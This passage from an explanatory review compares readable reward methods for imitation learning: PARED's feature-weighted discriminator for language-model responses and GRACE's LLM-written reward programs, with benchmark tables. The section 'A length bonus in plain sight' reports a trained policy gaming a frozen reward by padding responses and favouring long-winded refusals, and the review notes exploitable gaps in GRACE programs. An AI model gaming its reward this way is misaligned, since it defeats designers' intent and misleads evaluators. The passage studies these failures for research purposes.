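With the features alone, the discriminator could compare only averages, as Abbeel and Ng's method does. The squares and products let it compare spreads and correlations too. Wiliński and colleagues show that this discriminator does no better than chance if and only if all 44 averages are the same for the demonstrations and the policy's responses. No other difference affects the reward. Suppose the demonstrator's responses are either 300 or 700 tokens long, while the policy's lengths follow a bell curve with the same average and spread. If nothing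 else differs, the discriminator can't tell the two apart. It also can't penalise a policy for inventing sources unless the inventions change one of the eight features.

The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic data set twice, once for adults and once for children aged about 9 to 13. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy served both and received a label for the audience. During training, Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminators on every batch of new responses, giving equal weight to recent and initial data.

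Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the percentage of wins, leaving out ties. The policies in the last two rows were trained without a discriminator, using the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward.

| Training | Qwen2.5 (3 billion), 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen2.5, 500 demonstrations | Gemma 3 (4 billion), 4,000 demonstrations |
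|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79.0 | 57.9 | 50.1 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 64.6 | 51.7 |
| Cloning, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| Average score | 72.4 | – | 68.4 |
| Cloning, then average score | 73.8 | – | 75.9 |

PARED worked best after cloning. On its own, it beat cloning for Qwen2.5 with 500 demonstrations but not with 4,000, and the two were about level for Gemma 3. In a further test of Qwen2.5, with different prompts and with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED alone did best. It had a win rate of 71.7%, compared with 66.6% for cloning followed by PARED and 56.1% for cloning alone.

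The last row shows whether learning the weights from demonstrations helps. It helped by 12 points for Qwen2.5, but for Gemma 3 the plain average of two scores did better than the learned formula by 14 points. A designer who already has good features may therefore not need a discriminator to combine them.

The gain after cloning is also hard to attribute to better imitation. When training started from the original Qwen2.5 model, PARED reduced a statistical distance between the model's features and those of the demonstrations from 0.065 to 0.020. When training started from the cloned model, the distance rose from 0.008 to 0.024 while the win rate improved. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths may explain part of the improvement.

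### A length bonus in plain sight

To test whether refitting is necessary, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once, froze them and trained the cloned Qwen2.5 on their scores. Anyone could see the problem in the weights on length and its square. Both were positive in both discriminators, so these terms rewarded each additional token more than the last. Length had a weight of +2.57 in the adult discriminator and +3.75 in the children's, and its square had weights of +2.75 and +0.88. A negative weight on the square would have let the reward peak near the demonstrations' average length of 532 tokens.

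The policy exploited this. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, even though the training also penalised large departures from the starting model. The discriminator's AUC, the probability that it scores a random demonstration above a random policy response, fell to 0.076, so it rated the policy's response as more expert-like in about 92% of comparisons. The judge's ratings did not match the discriminator's, and the policy's win rate against the original model was only 58.1%.

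When Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminators during training, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate was 85.8%.

The frozen neural discriminator in the distillation experiment failed in much the same way as the frozen formula, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Being readable did not prevent the exploit, and a plot of response length would have revealed it with either discriminator. But with readable weights, an engineer can also find the cause before any training and delete the length feature. Without that feature, the frozen discriminators trained the cloned model to a win rate of 83.7%, almost as good as the 84.6% with refitting.

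Still, the weights show only that an exploit is possible. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the frozen experiment with length among the features, starting from the original model instead of the cloned one, and the responses stayed close in length to the demonstrations.

### Programs that compete to classify

A formula over fixed features can't express a condition such as "the agent is facing the red ball", but a program can. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write reward functions in Python, which take a state and return a number. Gradient training can't improve a program's text, so they used evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the candidates and keeps the best ones. The method has three phases:

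1. The language model reads some of the expert's trajectories and writes a first set of programs that should give the expert's states high rewards and all other states low ones.
2. The system picks programs from the set, favouring good classifiers. It shows the language model each program's code, some states that the program misjudged, and the rewards it gave them. The language model writes a corrected version, and the best programs survive. This repeats for up to 100 generations.
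3. The system trains a policy on the best program, adds the policy's trajectories to the non-expert examples, and goes back to improving the programs.

The measure of a good classifier is AIRL's loss, with the program's output in place of the learned network f.

Sapora and colleagues say they chose this loss to ensure transferable rewards. But AIRL's transfer theorem depends on a second network that absorbs the shaping, and GRACE has no such component. They also report no tests with changed dynamics, so it is unknown whether a GRACE reward would work in a maze with a moved wall or on a damaged robot.

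The third phase makes the method adversarial, because the programs then have to classify the behaviour of a policy that exploits them. Sapora and colleagues ran ten rounds of it for simulated robots. They skipped the extra rounds for grid worlds and phone apps, so they never revised those programs to correct an exploit that a trained policy had found.

If a program classifies well but a policy fails to learn from it, the system can prompt the language model to rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's trajectories. These additions can change which policy is best, because they aren't restricted to reward shaping that preserves it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every extra shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

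### What the programs check

One program rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. Its input is a text description of the screen. The program extracts the requested time from the instruction and gives 0.2 points if the Timer tab is selected. It then compares the digits entered so far with the requested ones, from left to right, and adds 0.7 times the share that matches. If all the digits are right, the reward is 100. For a five-minute timer, the digits are 500, so an agent that has typed 50 receives 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.67.

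Reading the code also exposes its gaps. The program contains a function that detects a running timer but never calls it, so the reward is 100 whether or not the timer is running. This is harmless if the task is only to enter the time, but not if the user wants the timer to start. The program also assumes one minute if the instruction contains no digits, so it would reward the agent for setting a one-minute timer when the user asked for "half an hour".

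Another program, for walking to a named object in a grid world, gives a reward of 100 if the object is directly in front of the agent. Otherwise it gives 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the object in steps. A reader can work out from the program that this reward lacks the survival bias that ruined GAIL on similar tasks. The best place to loiter is next to the object, facing away, where the agent collects 0.5 per step. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so loitering yields no more than 50, less than the 100 for finishing. Checking a neural discriminator for the same bias would require testing many states, and the result could change with the next update.

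The program for the one-legged Hopper is much shorter, at 36 lines, but harder to understand because it adds and subtracts multiples of numbered inputs without naming them. In the simulator's standard order, input 5 is the robot's forward speed, and the program adds 3 points per unit of it, which is sensible for a robot that should hop forwards. Inputs 0 and 1 are the height and tilt of the torso. A comment in the code misleadingly describes a bonus when they are negative, but the line it refers to subtracts 2 points per unit, and a later line subtracts another half point.

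### How the programs compare with neural rewards

Sapora and colleagues trained policies on the programs, on GAIL and AIRL rewards, and on the true reward. The table shows average returns over five runs for four simulated robots, with two different language models writing the programs:

| Reward | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2,212 | 2,675 | 6,239 | 6,455 |
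| GRACE with GPT-4o | 2,143 | 2,072 | 5,707 | 5,809 |
| GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | 2,106 | 2,229 | 6,085 | 5,921 |
| GAIL, 10 trajectories | 1,902 | 790 | 3,871 | 4,772 |
| GAIL, 200 trajectories | 2,056 | 1,982 | 5,521 | 6,521 |
| AIRL, 200 trajectories | 2,028 | 2,108 | 4,308 | 6,512 |

The programs did at least as well as the neural rewards on Hopper and Ant. On Walker, GRACE's results varied so much between runs that the ranking is unreliable. On Humanoid, both neural rewards with 200 trajectories matched the true reward, while the programs fell about 10% short. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. They let it write code to analyze such data, for example by computing the average of each input for expert and non-expert states, and this worked for the simpler robots.

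GRACE's advantage looks far larger in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per task, a single policy trained on many tasks with GRACE's programs as the reward succeeded in 92% of episodes. GAIL reached 31% with 2,000 trajectories per task, and training on the true reward reached 95%. GRACE beat the true reward on some tasks, such as going to a door (99% to 74%), probably because its programs reward partial progress, while the true reward is given only for success.

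The comparison with GAIL is uneven, however, because GRACE's programs read a table of object types and colours, while GAIL's discriminator had to learn from images.

The language model may also have seen BabyAI's code during its own training, so Sapora and colleagues invented three tasks. On two of them, the policy learned almost nothing even with the true reward. On the third, opening the door that matches a key's colour, the policy succeeded in 79% of episodes with the true reward, 35% with GRACE and 20% with GAIL. GRACE still beat GAIL, but it fell much further short of the true reward than on most of the existing tasks.

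The phone experiment provides less evidence. Policies trained on the programs succeeded at three clock tasks about as often as those trained on the true reward, but with both rewards, the success rate stayed near 70% throughout training. A reward from which the policy learned very little would have produced a similar result.

### How readable are they really?

Length is the only one of PARED's eight features that a person could measure. The scores for helpfulness and harmlessness come from Gemma, a neural network with nine times as many parameters as the Qwen2.5 policy. A reader can see the weight on harmlessness, but not why Gemma gave a response 7 points instead of 9. Some of the opacity has therefore moved from the discriminator to its inputs. If the policy learns to get high scores from Gemma for responses that don't deserve them, refitting the discriminator changes how much those scores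 count but doesn't correct them.

The names of the features can also mislead. Gemma's instructions limit the helpfulness score of any refusal to 1 or 2, even if the user asked for something dangerous. A negative weight on helpfulness in the children's discriminator would therefore mean that the expert often refuses, not that it is unhelpful in the everyday sense. The topics have no names, and the topic model finds new topics for each run. In a simpler discriminator that used only length and topics, the largest weight for adults was +3.41 on the product of length and topic 5. Someone would have to look up the words in topic 5 to interpret that weight.

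Products also mean that no single weight gives the effect of length. In the children's discriminator, the product of length and helpfulness has a weight of −4.52, and the product of length and harmlessness has one of +4.32. If a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, and a harmful answer with the same length and topics scores 9 and 1, then 100 extra tokens raise the refusal's logit by 0.37 more than the harmful answer's. The frozen reward therefore encouraged long-winded refusals in particular, which the weight of +3.75 on length doesn't show.

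That weight is also partly arbitrary. The five topic shares always add up to 1, so the five products of length and a topic share add up to the length. Subtracting 3.75 from the weight on length and adding 3.75 to the weight on each product would therefore leave every response's score unchanged. Only a penalty on large weights determines which of these versions the fitting procedure produces. Working out how the score changes with length for typical responses is more reliable than reading any single weight.

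Reward programs can also be hard to read. The timer program is about 220 lines long, mostly text processing, and its unused function and one-minute default are easy to overlook. The problem isn't specific to GRACE. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes reward code from a task description and revises it according to how well policies learn. According to *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), Eureka's rewards are effective but lack interpretability and a structure of reusable parts. GRACE did develop reusable parts when it learned many tasks at once. After about ten generations, the language model mostly reused functions it had already written, such as one that finds the agent's position.

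### Readable and still wrong

Even a clear reward may be only one of many that fit the demonstrations. In a task where the agent had to open two doors in a given order, GRACE often produced programs that ignored the order. In a sorting task, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A missing condition is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the reader has to know that it should be there. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a suitable failed attempt to the examples easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice the error first, or the policy has to make the mistake during training.

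GRACE adds the language model's general knowledge to the demonstrations. Most of the non-expert examples for the phone tasks came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, so a program that only checked whether the clock app was open would have classified those examples correctly. The language model wrote a program based on digits instead because its general knowledge includes what a timer is for. This knowledge makes a sensible reward more likely, but it can also hide an expert's unusual goal, because the language model might write the usual reward anyway if that reward classified the examples well enough.

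Sapora and colleagues measured how many examples it takes to get accurate programs in BabyAI. With eight non-expert trajectories and one expert trajectory, the programs were right on 59% of the test data on average. With eight expert trajectories, they were right on all of it. Eight is very few, but the non-expert test data came from an untrained agent that rarely comes close to success, so a perfect result doesn't rule out programs that a trained policy could exploit.

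PARED's formula can also fit the data for the wrong reason. In a separate test, the discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses with an AUC of 0.875. When the comparison responses also came from GPT-5.1, but without the instructions for adults or children, the AUC was only 0.676. Much of what the first discriminators learned may therefore be differences between the two models rather than the right way to treat each audience.

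Some researchers look for the missing information outside the demonstrations. Demonstrations teach a robot how to do a task but not which details of the state matter, so *Masked IRL* uses a language model to combine them with verbal instructions that can specify what the robot should pay attention to. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that infer a single reward from a language model's behaviour as overconfident, and proposes a Bayesian framework that accounts for ambiguity in the reward. A readable formula may make overconfidence worse, because its exact weights look more certain than they are.

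### The price of a readable form

Restricting the reward limits what it can express, and how much this hurts performance depends on whether the designer's chosen form suits the task. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, cost functions built from fixed features worked well on Hopper but did worse than random actions on Ant. GRACE's programs worked on both, since code can combine the inputs freely, but fell behind on Humanoid. Nobody has measured how much the restriction hurts PARED, because Wiliński and colleagues did not compare it with a neural discriminator that reads the whole response.

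Such a comparison might even favour the restricted version. Damani and colleagues found that the policy's stories scored lower with the judge when the discriminator read whole stories instead of summaries. Leaving out irrelevant details loses some information, but it also removes shortcuts the discriminator could use.

The restriction also shifts work to the designer. PARED's designers had an easy start because GPT-5.1's instructions named helpfulness and safety as the two things to optimise, and PARED's features measured exactly those. With human demonstrators, they would have had to guess what the people cared about. Damani and colleagues point out that language models reduce this work, because a designer can describe a feature in a prompt instead of programming a way to measure it. But each feature measured this way makes the reward depend on another network's output. GRACE needs no list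 of features, but it needs states that a program can process and about 2,000 language model calls for each robot task.

Camera images are the hardest case for readable rewards. Sapora and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go to a cat, when cats are very difficult to recognise with handwritten rules. They suggest letting the program call a ready-made object detector, or leaving one difficult part of the reward to a small neural network. The program's overall logic would remain readable, but the detector could make mistakes that a reader of the program can't see. The reward would then have the same weakness as PARED's, although the detector could be tested separately on labelled images.

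A designer who doesn't know which features to choose could first train an opaque discriminator and then examine it to find them. Sohm and colleagues suggest this because their Klask discriminator, though useless as a reward, had picked out closeness to the ball. They conclude that probing a discriminator can replace some of the manual tuning of a reward. But their test was easier than a real search because they already knew that closeness mattered to the expert.
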